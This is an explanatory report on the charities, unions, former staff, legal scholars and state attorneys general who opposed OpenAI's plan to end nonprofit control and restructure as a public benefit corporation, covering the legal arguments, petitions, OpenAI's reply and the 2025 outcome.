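# Public Opposition Campaigns Against OpenAI's For-Profit Conversion

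## What did OpenAI plan to change, and who could stop it?

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, began as a charity, and a nonprofit board has had legal control of its business ever since. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end that control and let a for-profit company run the business. Charities, labor unions, former employees, researchers, law professors, watchdog groups and rival companies campaigned against the plan. OpenAI dropped part of the plan in May 2025 and completed a changed version that October, under conditions negotiated by the attorneys general of Delaware and California. In 2026 opponents began pressing the two states to enforce those conditions.

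### A charity with a company inside it

Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, founded the organization in December 2015 with Elon Musk and several others. OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), filed to register it as a charity in California, includes a copy of its founding certificate. The certificate defined OpenAI's purpose fairly loosely, as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology that would benefit the public. Other clauses were stricter, stating that the corporation was "not organized for the private gain of any person" and that its property was "irrevocably dedicated" to its purposes. If OpenAI shut down, any assets left after paying its debts would have to go to another charity or to a government.

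OpenAI had no stockholders. Under its bylaws, the directors were the only members, so only they could elect or remove directors. In 2016 OpenAI applied for tax-exempt status. According to ABC News' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, it told the tax authorities that it would work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

OpenAI rewrote its purpose in 2020, and since then it has been "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". OpenAI's Charter, its published statement of principles, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The new wording concerns how AGI affects people, whoever builds it. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter against the restructuring by former OpenAI staff, lawyers and researchers, relied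 heavily on this point. It quoted OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had said in 2019 that the goal "isn't to be the ones to build it".

OpenAI had already changed its structure once to raise money. OpenAI (2024) reports that it had received $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk. By 2019, its leaders estimated that building AGI would take about $10 billion, more than any charity would raise in donations. So they created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, and put it under the nonprofit's board.

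OpenAI (2019) called the subsidiary a "capped-profit" company. Investors agreed in advance to a cap on their returns, which for the first round was 100 times the investment. An investor who put in $10 million could get back at most $1 billion, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. The cap was too high to affect an ordinary successful startup and was meant for the case in which OpenAI built AGI and made enormous profits.

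Investors and employees also signed papers with a large purple box at the top, which warned that the duty to the Charter came first even if they lost their stakes. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) quotes the subsidiary's operating agreement, which gave the mission "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit".

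The nonprofit's board had the legal power to fire OpenAI's chief executive, but it may have had less control in practice. When it removed Altman in late 2023, most of the employees threatened to quit unless he returned, as The Markup's *California Is Investigating OpenAI’s Conversion To a For-Profit Company* recounts. He was back within days.

### The plan of December 2024

On December 27, 2024, OpenAI announced plans to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. The PBC would issue ordinary shares and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would swap its existing interest for some of those shares, at a value set by independent financial advisors. It would then hire its own leaders and staff and do charitable work in fields such as health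 care, education and science.

OpenAI wanted to change its structure so it could raise more capital. It wrote that investors wanted to back the company but, at this scale, needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". It promoted the plan as a way to make the nonprofit one of the best-resourced in history.

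OpenAI never explicitly wrote that the nonprofit would lose control, an omission The Markup noticed at the time. But the nonprofit would have had little control if it held shares and made grants while another company ran the business. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also described the plan as one that would have removed the nonprofit from overseeing the for-profit side. OpenAI didn't say what would happen to the profit caps, though ordinary shares have no limit on what they can earn. Not for Private Gain later described the proposal as a typical PBC next to an entirely separate charity, with no explicit connection to AI safety.

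### Whom the directors answer to

Directors of any corporation owe a fiduciary duty, meaning they must act carefully and loyally in someone else's interest. Most of the dispute was over whose interest OpenAI's directors would have to serve.

A charity's directors must pursue its charitable purpose, the aim written into its founding documents, and protect the money and property that serve it. Delaware's Supreme Court called this a "special duty" in a 1991 case, *Oberly v. Kirby*, which Not for Private Gain cited throughout its letter. Under a related doctrine, charitable trust, whatever people give to a charity, or the charity builds up, must go to its stated purpose rather than to another good cause. In a 1977 case about a hospital charity, a California appeals court wrote that the issue was "not the desirability of the new use" but whether it fitted the purpose. A promise of generous spending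 on health and education therefore did not resolve the objections of OpenAI's critics. Such spending is charitable, but it is arguably not OpenAI's charitable purpose.

Directors of an ordinary Delaware business corporation, by contrast, must seek to maximize its long-term value for stockholders, a rule that a Delaware court restated in a decision covered in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026). A PBC falls between the two. Under the Delaware Code's *Duties of directors* (2018), its board must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation.

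| Legal form | What the directors must serve | Who can hold them to it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Delaware corporation | Long-term value for stockholders | Stockholders |
| Delaware PBC | A balance of profit, affected people and a stated public benefit | Stockholders with a large enough holding |
| OpenAI's 2019 capped-profit subsidiary | The mission, ahead of profit | The nonprofit's board, which itself answers to the attorneys general |
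| Charity, such as the OpenAI nonprofit | The charitable purpose | The attorney general |

A PBC's directors have to consider the public, but the company's public benefit doesn't give them a legal duty to any member of the public. Under the Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* (2023), only stockholders who hold at least 2% of the shares, alone or together, can sue over how directors balance the public benefit against other interests. If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough.

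OpenAI's *Our structure* values a 26% stake at roughly $130 billion as of October 2025, which makes the whole company worth about $500 billion and a 2% stake about $10 billion. Even a plaintiff with a stake that large has a hard case, because PBC directors get a statutory version of the business judgment rule, under which courts mostly defer to decisions that directors make in good faith and without a conflict of interest. Delaware Lawyer's *Peaceful Coexistence?* (2022) adds that a PBC must report to its stockholders on the public benefit only every two years and needs no outside certification.

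Not for Private Gain argued that, under these rules, the only people able to sue over the balance would be shareholders with strong financial reasons to tip it toward profit. This is mostly right, but the nonprofit would also have owned PBC stock, very probably more than 2%, and so could have sued on the mission's behalf. It is less clear whether it would have wanted to, because under the plan its charitable budget would have depended on the value of that stock.

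These are also only the default rules. A company can write stricter duties into its certificate, and in a second letter in May 2025, Not for Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI had already done something similar in the operating agreement of its existing subsidiary. The effect of becoming a public benefit corporation therefore depended largely on what OpenAI wrote into the documents and on who could insist on stricter terms.

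### Why it came down to two state officials

To sue, a person needs standing, the legal right to bring that particular claim, which usually requires having suffered a personal loss. A charity's purpose benefits the public at large, or in OpenAI's case everyone alive, so hardly anyone can show a loss that others don't share. If courts let in anyone who disagreed with how a charity used its money, charities would spend much of that money on lawyers. American states have mostly left these suits to the attorney general, who sues on the public's behalf. Narrow exceptions exist for a charity's own directors and for some people with a special interest in it, but they don't cover a worried ChatGPT user.

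The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company* (2025) notes that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had authority because OpenAI, like most big corporations, was incorporated there. Delaware law therefore governs OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and its directors' duties. Jennings's office regards itself as the representative of a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which it identified in OpenAI's case as "all of humanity".

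California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had authority because OpenAI operates in the state and keeps its charitable assets there. State law gives his office primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts in California and protecting their assets. OpenAI ultimately did not contest this, and signed an agreement with the California Department of Justice (2025) stating that the nonprofit "operates and holds charitable assets in California".

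Both officials could investigate, negotiate, and sue if talks failed, without a new law or anyone's permission. A lawsuit could do more than delay the deal, because under *Oberly* a transaction that clearly threatens a charity's purpose or assets is not legally binding, even if directors with no personal stake have approved it. Investors about to put in tens of billions of dollars would not want a court to undo the deal afterwards, which probably explains much of the two offices' leverage.

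Both attorneys general had begun looking into the conversion before OpenAI published its plan. Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, after news reports of a conversion, and her office later hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company to analyze the deal. On December 6, one of Bonta's deputies wrote to OpenAI to ask about the restructuring, the value of its assets, and how it intended to move them out of the nonprofit. Most of the public campaigns came later, though the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen had already urged California to investigate OpenAI after Altman's firing and return.

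Frazier, a legal scholar, thinks this is a bad way to settle such a question because state attorneys general lack the resources and often the political will to police companies of this size. He would rather have Congress charter frontier AI labs directly. He may be right, but no such charter existed in 2025. People who wanted to stop OpenAI had two offices to persuade, so a large part of the campaign consisted of letters and petitions to Jennings and Bonta. The San Francisco Foundation published one petition asking California to sue.

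OpenAI also faced deadlines from investors. Those in its $6.6 billion funding round of October 2024 could ask for their money back if it did not change its structure within two years, according to Axios' *OpenAI raises $6.6 billion in largest VC round ever* (2024). SoftBank Group's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025) states that a second payment of up to $30 billion would shrink to $10 billion if OpenAI had not finished restructuring by the end of 2025 or, in some circumstances, early 2026.

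The main dates are these:

- **December 27, 2024:** OpenAI publishes its plan for a PBC that runs the business and a nonprofit that holds shares and does charity work.
- **May 5, 2025:** After talks with both attorneys general and with civic leaders, OpenAI (2025) announces that the nonprofit will keep control. The business will still become a PBC, and ordinary stock will replace the capped profits.
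- **October 28, 2025:** The restructuring closes, with conditions from both states. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, writing as chair of the board, gives the new names: the nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group PBC.
- **May 18, 2026:** A federal judge in Oakland, California dismisses Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI because he filed it too late, as Ortutay (2026), in *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*, reports. Musk says that he will appeal.

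## What did California charities and unions ask the state to do?

About a month after OpenAI published its plan, 27 leaders of California foundations and nonprofits wrote to Attorney General Rob Bonta. Fred Blackwell of the San Francisco Foundation, one of the largest community foundations in the country, led the group with Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity, a nonprofit that works to close the Latino wealth gap. The coalition later called itself EyesOnOpenAI. Most of its members worked on housing, health, civil rights or poverty rather than AI. They had a stake as charities because people might trust the whole sector less if a startup could use a charity's tax breaks while small and drop the charity once it was worth billions.

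The letter, the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Request for Attorney General Action* (2025), asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI's past conduct and its plan. It also asked him to block the restructuring in court until OpenAI had an independent valuation and governance free of profit incentives. The signers seem to have been in a hurry, since they misdated the first page 2024 and left the word "CITE" in a footnote where a reference should be.

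Bonta's office had given OpenAI until January 8 to answer its December questions. A spokesperson would not tell CalMatters (2025) whether OpenAI had done so.

On April 9, the coalition submitted its formal complaint, a 29-page petition. It had about 60 members by then, according to Bloomberg Law's *Block OpenAI For-Profit Conversion, California Petitioners Urge* (2025), which described the petition as a formal step that would oblige Bonta to respond. No union had signed in January, but by April the Teamsters' California public affairs council, the food workers' union UFCW's western states council, and United Domestic Workers had joined. The unions gave the campaign more political weight, but the petition makes no demand about jobs and mentions job losses only in a list of AI's possible harms.

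### The legal case

The petitioners first had to show that California had the authority to act. The San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accepted that, under the internal affairs doctrine, Delaware law governed the nonprofit's internal matters, such as its bylaws and board meetings. But it argued that the doctrine did not cover the charity's property, which OpenAI had built up in California.

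They supported this with *Lidow v. Superior Court*, a 2012 case in which a California appeals court allowed an exception where another state has a more significant relationship to the dispute. *Lidow* involved a dismissed chief executive, not a charity, so it is fairly indirect support. California's charity statute was probably the better argument, because it covers out-of-state charities that do business or hold property in the state.

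The rest of the petitioners' case depended on OpenAI's move in 2019 of its staff, work and computing resources into its new for-profit subsidiary. They argued that everything OpenAI had until then was charitable property, including its research as well as its donations and grants, which came to almost $50 million in 2018 alone. The research had produced a widely used toolkit for training AI systems, a team of neural networks that beat the world champions at the video game Dota 2, and GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

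The petitioners conceded that moving the nonprofit's assets to a subsidiary was "technically acceptable", but only because the nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. They took this rule from two federal tax cases about charities that had gone into business with for-profit health companies. If the transfer was lawful only because of that control, a plan to give up control would remove the justification for the whole transfer. The petitioners also argued that the nonprofit had already lost control in practice.

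The petitioners cited the failed dismissal of Sam Altman in November 2023 as evidence. The board fired him because it no longer trusted him to be honest with it, including about OpenAI's safety processes. It also had not known that he personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund with $175 million in commitments. The petitioners stressed that the employees who forced his return stood to gain from OpenAI's profits, as did Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. They quoted three nonprofit-law scholars, Ellen Aprill, Rose Chan Loui and Jill Horwitz, who had concluded that Altman seemed to be "in charge and not the board".

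This is good evidence that the board couldn't use its main power without enormous damage. It is weaker evidence that the board had lost that power, because the directors gave way under pressure and no one overruled them. The petitioners were also careless with some details. They wrote that the board learned from Twitter about the full release of GPT-2, but the article they cited has a headline about the launch of ChatGPT.

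The petitioners also objected to a change in OpenAI's stated purpose. Its 2015 certificate said it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", meaning it would publish its technology for anyone to use. In 2020 OpenAI replaced "open source" with "distribute". The petitioners admitted that there were serious arguments against open-source AI, but objected that the change came soon after Microsoft's first investment and let OpenAI sell its models as a private service. They argued that under charitable trust law, money given before 2020, and whatever OpenAI developed with it, was still bound to the old purpose. The timing does look suspicious, but the words "seek to" and "when applicable" already gave OpenAI a lot of discretion.

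The petitioners' last argument was about federal tax. To stay tax-exempt, a charity must operate for its charitable purposes and must not let its earnings go to insiders, a violation known as private inurement. The petitioners compared OpenAI to a nonprofit that ran self-improvement seminars under license from for-profit companies. In 1979 the US Tax Court found that the seminar nonprofit was "simply the instrument to subsidize the for-profit corporations".

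The petitioners claimed that Microsoft would get 75% of OpenAI's profits until it recovered its $13 billion, and then 49% until it reached a cap of about $92 billion, while the nonprofit got 2%. They relied on news stories and newsletters, and cited a Reddit post for the history of Microsoft's investments. OpenAI had never published these terms in full, so Bonta would have needed its contracts to check the figures.

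### Halting the plan and moving the money

The coalition asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI with forensic accountants and then sue. It wanted a court to stop the restructuring until OpenAI had accounted for everything the charity had received, spent and developed. It then wanted OpenAI to transfer all the charitable assets to one or more charities "fully independent of OpenAI", with boards that OpenAI's managers and investors could not influence.

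It was unclear how much this would come to. In April the coalition's press release, the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets*, put the charitable assets at "up to $300 billion". In January the coalition had used $157 billion. Both figures were investors' valuations of the whole company, but Microsoft, other investors and employees had claims on much of that value. The petition's minimum was lower, at $97.4 billion, which a group led by Elon Musk had offered for the nonprofit's assets in February and which was about a third of OpenAI's valuation at the time.

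Even a careful valuation would have involved a lot of guessing, because the nonprofit's right to profits above the caps was worth little unless OpenAI became enormously profitable. The petitioners also wanted the valuation to include the nonprofit's right to direct OpenAI, which has no market price. (Some legal scholars and former employees thought that no sum could make up for losing it.)

The coalition did not oppose a for-profit OpenAI in principle. Blackwell told KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* that the coalition was "not opposed to any conversion of nonprofit to for-profit" and wanted the assets accounted for and an independent entity at the end. This doesn't fit easily with the petitioners' legal argument that the nonprofit's control had made the whole structure lawful, because their remedy would have released OpenAI's business from that control once it had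 paid. They answered that the control no longer worked, so the public would do better with money in independent hands. Whether that is right depends on how much a charity with money but no control could do about AGI.

### The health-plan precedent

The coalition based its proposed remedy on California's experience with health insurers. When nonprofit health plans and providers around the United States became for-profit companies in the 1980s and 1990s, regulators in California and elsewhere required them to transfer the value they had built up as charities to new foundations. The coalition counted more than 60 such foundations, with combined initial assets of about $10 billion.

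Blue Cross of California was the largest case the petition described. In January 1993 the nonprofit moved most of its managed care business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint. Under pressure from the attorney general and the state's Department of Corporations, which regulated health plans, Blue Cross agreed to fund two foundations, The California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, with stock and cash worth over $3 billion. Another insurer, Health Net, set up The California Wellness Foundation with $300 million in cash and 80% of the new company's stock, according to the San Francisco Foundation's *Coalition Requests Attorney General Action to Protect OpenAI’s Charitable Assets* (2025). The Endowment and the Wellness Foundation, which both signed the petition, existed because an earlier attorney general had done what they were asking Bonta to do.

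Like OpenAI, Blue Cross had grown as a charity and first moved its operations into a subsidiary it controlled. The public still had a claim to the charity's value after that move, and the attorney general got results through pressure and negotiation.

But OpenAI's position was different in at least three ways:

- **Purpose:** A foundation that makes health grants can carry on much of what a nonprofit health plan was for. A foundation that could only make grants would have little influence over how OpenAI builds AGI.
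- **Valuation:** A health insurer has members and premiums that an appraiser can value. OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of $3.7 billion, and almost all of its value lay in what investors hoped it would become.
- **Law:** In 1996 California passed a statute requiring public input, an independent valuation and the attorney general's written consent before a health care conversion. It had no equivalent for AI companies, so Bonta had to rely on his general powers over charities and the threat of a lawsuit.

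The difference in purpose seems the most serious. The precedent shows that a state can recover a charity's money, the coalition's main goal, but not that money is a good substitute for control of an AI developer.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI answered the petition on May 15, in a 13-page letter from two law firms, Jenner & Block and Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz. Ten days earlier, it had announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) used the new plan to accuse the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" and said it was "just not true" that OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control over its core work.

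OpenAI's criticism was accurate in May but unfair to a document written in April, when its December plan still stood. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* (Lovely, 2025), the journalist's account that made the letter public, pointed out that OpenAI was criticizing the coalition for correctly describing OpenAI's own proposal.

The lawyers then made three legal arguments. They denied that OpenAI had diverted any charitable assets. They wrote that the nonprofit's assets were mainly its financial interests in the subsidiary, which it still held. In 2019, they said, the nonprofit had received a capped stake in return for what it transferred, in addition to its right to profits above the caps. They added that an independent appraiser had found the exchange fair. This answers part of the petition, because the petitioners had assumed that the nonprofit would get nothing until investors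 had made 100 times their money. But the lawyers didn't give the amount or name the appraiser, which the coalition wanted Bonta to find out.

OpenAI's lawyers also objected to the cases the petitioners cited. One concerned fraudulent telemarketers, and another a nonprofit accused of giving property to its members for nothing. Those facts are indeed nothing like OpenAI's, but the petitioners had cited the cases for the general rule that a charity's assets are held in trust. The lawyers neither accepted nor rejected that rule, arguing that OpenAI would win "even accepting" it.

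On tax, OpenAI's lawyers argued that a charity may work through a business that also enriches investors and employees, as long as the charity keeps control. They gave the example of Mozilla, whose nonprofit foundation controls the company that makes Firefox. The example supports the general principle but not much more. Mozilla's foundation owns all of its company, which Google and Yahoo have paid as customers, while OpenAI's investors had rights to a large share of its profits. The lawyers had a better point about who should decide such tax questions. In April, Bonta's own office had turned down Musk's request to sue on the state's behalf and written that these questions were for the Internal Revenue Service.

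Their third argument was that the remedies no longer made sense. The petitioners wanted to stop a restructuring that OpenAI had dropped, and to use a competitor's bid, which the lawyers called a "sham bid", to value a transfer of control that would not happen. This was the strongest part of the letter, because under the new plan the nonprofit alone would appoint the PBC's directors and could remove them at any time for any reason. It could also veto a sale of the company or a change to its mission. But the lawyers acknowledged that these directors would have a PBC's duty to balance interests, which is weaker than the old duty to put the mission first.

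In a footnote, the lawyers rejected the comparison with health plans. They wrote that no nonprofit was converting and that the actions of the 1990s had relied on a statute about health facilities. They were right that the statute did not apply to OpenAI, but their claim about the 1990s is doubtful, at least for Blue Cross. By the coalition's dates, the statute came three years after Blue Cross moved its business to WellPoint, so it can't have been the original source of the state's leverage.

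They gave a very different account of November 2023. They said Altman had returned after "a wave of support" from nearly all employees, and that OpenAI had since added five independent directors, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and a whistleblower hotline. They called it an "outrageous claim" that employees had acted solely for money. The petitioners had not used the word "solely", though they had stressed the employees' financial stakes.

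A former employee who signed the letter supporting Altman told Lovely that staff were about to sell shares to outside investors at the time and that "people had millions of dollars on the line, myself included." The same person said many signed because they thought the company would otherwise collapse. Employees probably had both motives. Either way, OpenAI's lawyers did not explain how a future board could dismiss a chief executive whose staff threatened to leave with him, and they did not reply to the complaint about open source.

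Much of the letter was about Musk, whom the lawyers named nearly twenty times. They wrote that powerful detractors had "sponsored a false narrative", and that the petitioners' positions echoed those of competitors who would gain from OpenAI's downfall. The arguments did overlap. In January the coalition had written that companies suing OpenAI "argue persuasively", and in April it used Musk's bid as its price floor. But the lawyers gave no evidence that Musk had funded or directed the coalition, and he would have benefited little from the petitioners' demand that independent charities get the money. Aguilar complained to Lovely that OpenAI was implying that the coalition worked with Musk while sending coalition members friendly emails about partnership. OpenAI later pursued this suspicion by subpoenaing the San Francisco Foundation.

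The coalition was still dissatisfied after the May announcement. In statements collected in the San Francisco Foundation's *News Round-Up*, Blackwell said that OpenAI had not dealt with the "fundamental problem" of whether the nonprofit was independent of profit-seeking. The coalition met Bonta that month and wrote to him again in June.

By then it had adjusted its request, Nonprofit Quarterly reported. It wanted OpenAI to transfer the nonprofit assets unrelated to its commercial operations to a separate charity, with an openly chosen board that had authority to monitor OpenAI's business. The new request fitted the legal case better than the April remedy because it sought oversight of the company as well as money. But it didn't explain how to separate those assets from the rest, given that the nonprofit's main asset was its stake in the business.

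### The commission and the $50 million fund

OpenAI was meanwhile trying to win over the same charities. In early April, shortly before the petition, it announced a commission to advise its nonprofit on philanthropy. On April 15 it named the members:

- **Dolores Huerta**, who co-founded the United Farm Workers union
- **Monica Lozano**, a former newspaper executive who led a college-access foundation
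- **Robert Ross**, a former head of The California Endowment
- **Jack Oliver**, a lawyer who had co-chaired the anti-poverty ONE Campaign
- **Daniel Zingale**, the convener, who had advised California governors and also worked at the Endowment

The Endowment's current president had signed the petition against OpenAI six days earlier.

OpenAI asked the commission to report within 90 days on how the company's nonprofit could help with problems in health, education, science and public services, particularly in California. It did not ask whether the nonprofit should give up control. Obsolete's *Inside OpenAI's Controversial Plan to Abandon its Nonprofit Roots* noted that none of the commission's members had clear experience in AI governance. Fortune (2025) suggested that the commission might be only partly about philanthropy, since OpenAI needed Bonta's cooperation at the time.

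Aguilar had met OpenAI executives with Blackwell and found them attentive but short on details. He called the commission "a calculated PR stunt" and compared it to banks teaching other people financial literacy in response to the 2008 financial crisis. A former OpenAI employee told Obsolete that the commission felt "like a bribe to California", aimed at the nonprofits most likely to object. Michael Dorff, a law professor at UCLA, thought OpenAI's search for charitable uses of its technology was commendable but irrelevant to whether the nonprofit could abandon its mission.

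The commission was more independent than its critics had expected. Its July report, *Toward a People-First Future in The Age of Intelligence* (Huerta, Lozano and colleagues, 2025), urged OpenAI to strengthen the nonprofit's commitment to its mission, its independence, and safety and accountability. Zingale told Newsday that AI was too important to leave to any one sector, including private business. This was close to the coalition's argument, though the recommendations did not bind OpenAI.

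The day after the report came out, OpenAI promised an initial $50 million for nonprofits and community groups. It presented the money as a response to the commission, which had heard from more than 500 nonprofits and community experts, according to OpenAI's *A $50 million fund to build with communities*. The first grants, in December 2025, gave $40.5 million in unrestricted funding to 208 community organizations across the country. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports a further $9.5 million, which completed the original promise, and another $50 million for 2026.

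OpenAI did pay, and charities usually find unrestricted grants the most useful. But $50 million is about 0.04% of the foundation's $130 billion stake in the company. The foundation has also committed $25 billion to health research and reducing AI risks, though it had not said how quickly it would spend this when the first grants went out, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025).

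Before the fund existed, the former employee had given Obsolete the main objection to it: OpenAI was welcome to give billions to science and education but could not use this to get out of its mission. The grants did not quiet the coalition, and in 2026 its members were again writing to Bonta.

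## Why did researchers and legal scholars say nonprofit control could not be sold?

EyesOnOpenAI mainly wanted to put the charity's money under independent control. On April 17, 2025, eight days after the coalition filed its petition, another group wrote to Bonta and Jennings with a different priority. Not for Private Gain argued that control over OpenAI did more for the nonprofit's purpose than any payment could, and that the nonprofit's directors therefore had no right to give it up, even for a fair price.

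### The April letter

The organizers included Page Hedley, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 and 2018; the lawyer Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology; and Nathan Calvin and Sunny Gandhi of the AI policy group Encode AI. The letter lists ten former OpenAI staff among its signatories. Three signatories had won Nobel prizes: the economists Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Law professors from Harvard, Columbia, Georgetown and UCLA also signed, as did the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Margaret Mitchell and several small nonprofits.

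Some of these scholars were not natural supporters of companies with a social mission. Lucian Bebchuk of Harvard co-wrote the 2020 paper *The Illusory Promise of Stakeholder Governance*. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, summarize its argument that directors will put shareholders first because investors appoint them and often pay them according to the share price. Someone who believes that has good reason to distrust a PBC's promise to balance interests.

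The signatories made two requests, the first of which was that the attorneys general get answers to 13 questions. Sam Altman had told Congress in May 2023 that OpenAI's unusual structure kept it focused on its mission, and the signatories asked what had changed by September 2024 to turn its safeguards into obstacles. They also asked which directors stood to receive shares, who would own AGI, and whether the board had approved a funding round that depended on the restructuring.

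Their second request was to stop the restructuring and keep the nonprofit in control. But they thought the existing arrangement was inadequate, so they wanted a board with its own staff and budget, a majority of members without a financial interest in the business, and prompt answers from management. They also wanted the removal of any director who had undermined the integrity of the board's decision on the restructuring.

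They listed six safeguards in OpenAI's existing structure. The table shows what they thought would happen to each under the December plan and, from a second letter, under OpenAI's revised plan of May 2025.

| Safeguard | December 2024 plan | May 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | No | No by default |
| Leaders have a legal duty to advance the purpose, which the attorneys general can enforce | No | No by default |
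| Investors' profits have a cap, and the nonprofit owns the rest | Reportedly no | No |
| A majority of the board is independent | Unknown | Unknown |
| AGI, once developed, belongs to the nonprofit for humanity's benefit | No by default | No by default |
| OpenAI will stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project close to AGI | Unknown | Unknown |

The fifth safeguard could have mattered a great deal because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave Microsoft no rights to AGI, so the nonprofit would have decided what to do with it. The signatories suggested that the nonprofit might offer subsidized access or even hand control to a government body. The sixth safeguard, the stop-and-assist commitment, comes from OpenAI's Charter. On the two "unknown" entries, the signatories objected to OpenAI's silence rather than to anything it had announced.

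### Why a fair price would not be enough

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. OpenAI's charitable purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Building AGI is only one way to pursue that purpose.
2. Control over a leading AGI developer serves the purpose directly, because whoever has it can decide how the company builds, tests and releases its systems.
3. No amount of money could buy the nonprofit as much influence over AGI elsewhere.
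4. A charity's directors may not approve something that threatens its purpose.
5. The directors therefore may not give up control, even at a fair price.

OpenAI's board had treated the matter as a question of price. *The Mask Comes Off*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the board's chair, Bret Taylor, promising that the nonprofit would receive "full value for its current stake". The signatories thought this was the wrong test. They also doubted that the nonprofit would get anything for giving up control, because the plan only swapped its share of future profits for stock in the PBC.

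Even if control could be sold, the plan could have left out something quite valuable. In Transformer's *Is OpenAI being fair to its non-profit?*, Rose Chan Loui, who runs UCLA's program on nonprofit law, estimated that the nonprofit probably had a right to no more than half of future profits. Half of OpenAI's October 2024 valuation was $78.5 billion, excluding any value for control.

The signatories used an analogy to argue that the size of the payment didn't matter. In it, a nonprofit whose mission is to make nuclear technology safe and beneficial controls the Manhattan Project, and in 1943 it sells that control to a company to fund other charitable work. However good the other work is, the nonprofit has given up its mission at the moment it mattered most.

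The analogy fits the timing, since Altman had written in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. It fits the competition less well, because the United States had one Manhattan Project, while OpenAI was one of several companies trying to build AGI. Selling control of one project out of five would be a smaller loss, and how much smaller depends on whether one company is likely to get well ahead of the others.

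### What *Oberly v. Kirby* decided

The legal part of the argument depends mostly on *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), a Delaware Supreme Court case about a family foundation whose directors were four siblings. In 1985 they exchanged 80% of the foundation's assets, its shares in a company called Alleghany, for shares in American Express. All four siblings also owned Alleghany stock. Delaware's attorney general challenged the exchange as unfair to the foundation but lost, because the court found both the negotiations and the price fair.

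In the same judgment, however, the court set out the special duty that the signatories relied on. It added that any action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to a charity's purpose is *ultra vires*, or beyond the corporation's legal powers. Getting a good price for such an action would not bring it within those powers.

OpenAI could also have used the case. The court wrote that judges cannot "second-guess the wisdom of facially valid decisions" by a charity's directors. It also chose to apply corporate law, which it called "far more flexible and adaptable" than the law of trusts. If OpenAI's directors had honestly concluded that a rich foundation alongside a well-funded company would do more for humanity than the existing structure, a Delaware judge might well have accepted that.

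The burden of proof would have depended on which directors had a personal stake in the deal. Directors with a conflict of interest have to prove that a deal is entirely fair. If independent directors approve it, the attorney general has to prove at least that it threatens the nonprofit's purpose or assets. This is probably why the signatories asked so many questions about which directors would get shares.

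In a passage of *Oberly* particularly relevant to the December plan, the court considered whether the exchange was so fundamental that the foundation's members should have voted on it. It ruled that no vote was needed because the foundation's "business" was to hold investments and give away the profits, which it could do with either company's stock.

The OpenAI nonprofit's main job was to oversee an AI developer, and after the exchange it would mostly have made grants. By the court's reasoning, that looks like a change to the charity's purpose, even though OpenAI might have replied that it was also just exchanging one financial interest for another.

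The signatories' closest precedent for the claim that no price is enough was a Pennsylvania case. In 2002 the charitable trust behind the Milton Hershey School tried to sell its controlling interest in Hershey Foods, and the state's attorney general sued to stop it. The court noted the "symbiotic relationship" between the trust and the company and, according to the signatories, found that even a premium for control would be inadequate.

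Pennsylvania's rulings do not bind Delaware's courts, and the case involved a trust rather than a corporation, a distinction that mattered in *Oberly*. But if control of a chocolate company can be worth more than its market price to a school whose purpose was not making chocolate, control of an AI developer can surely be worth more than its market price to a charity whose purpose is about AGI.

### A hospital and an AI developer

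Suppose a buyer offers a charity $100 billion for control of its most important asset. Musk's group had offered about that much for the OpenAI nonprofit's assets in February.

First, suppose the asset is a hospital and the charity's purpose is to provide hospital care in its region. If a new hospital costs $2 billion, the charity could build 50 of them, hiring doctors and buying scanners on the open market. Even if the buyer runs the old hospital badly, patients can go to a new one. Money can replace nearly everything the charity gave up, so a regulator would mostly need to check that the price was high enough.

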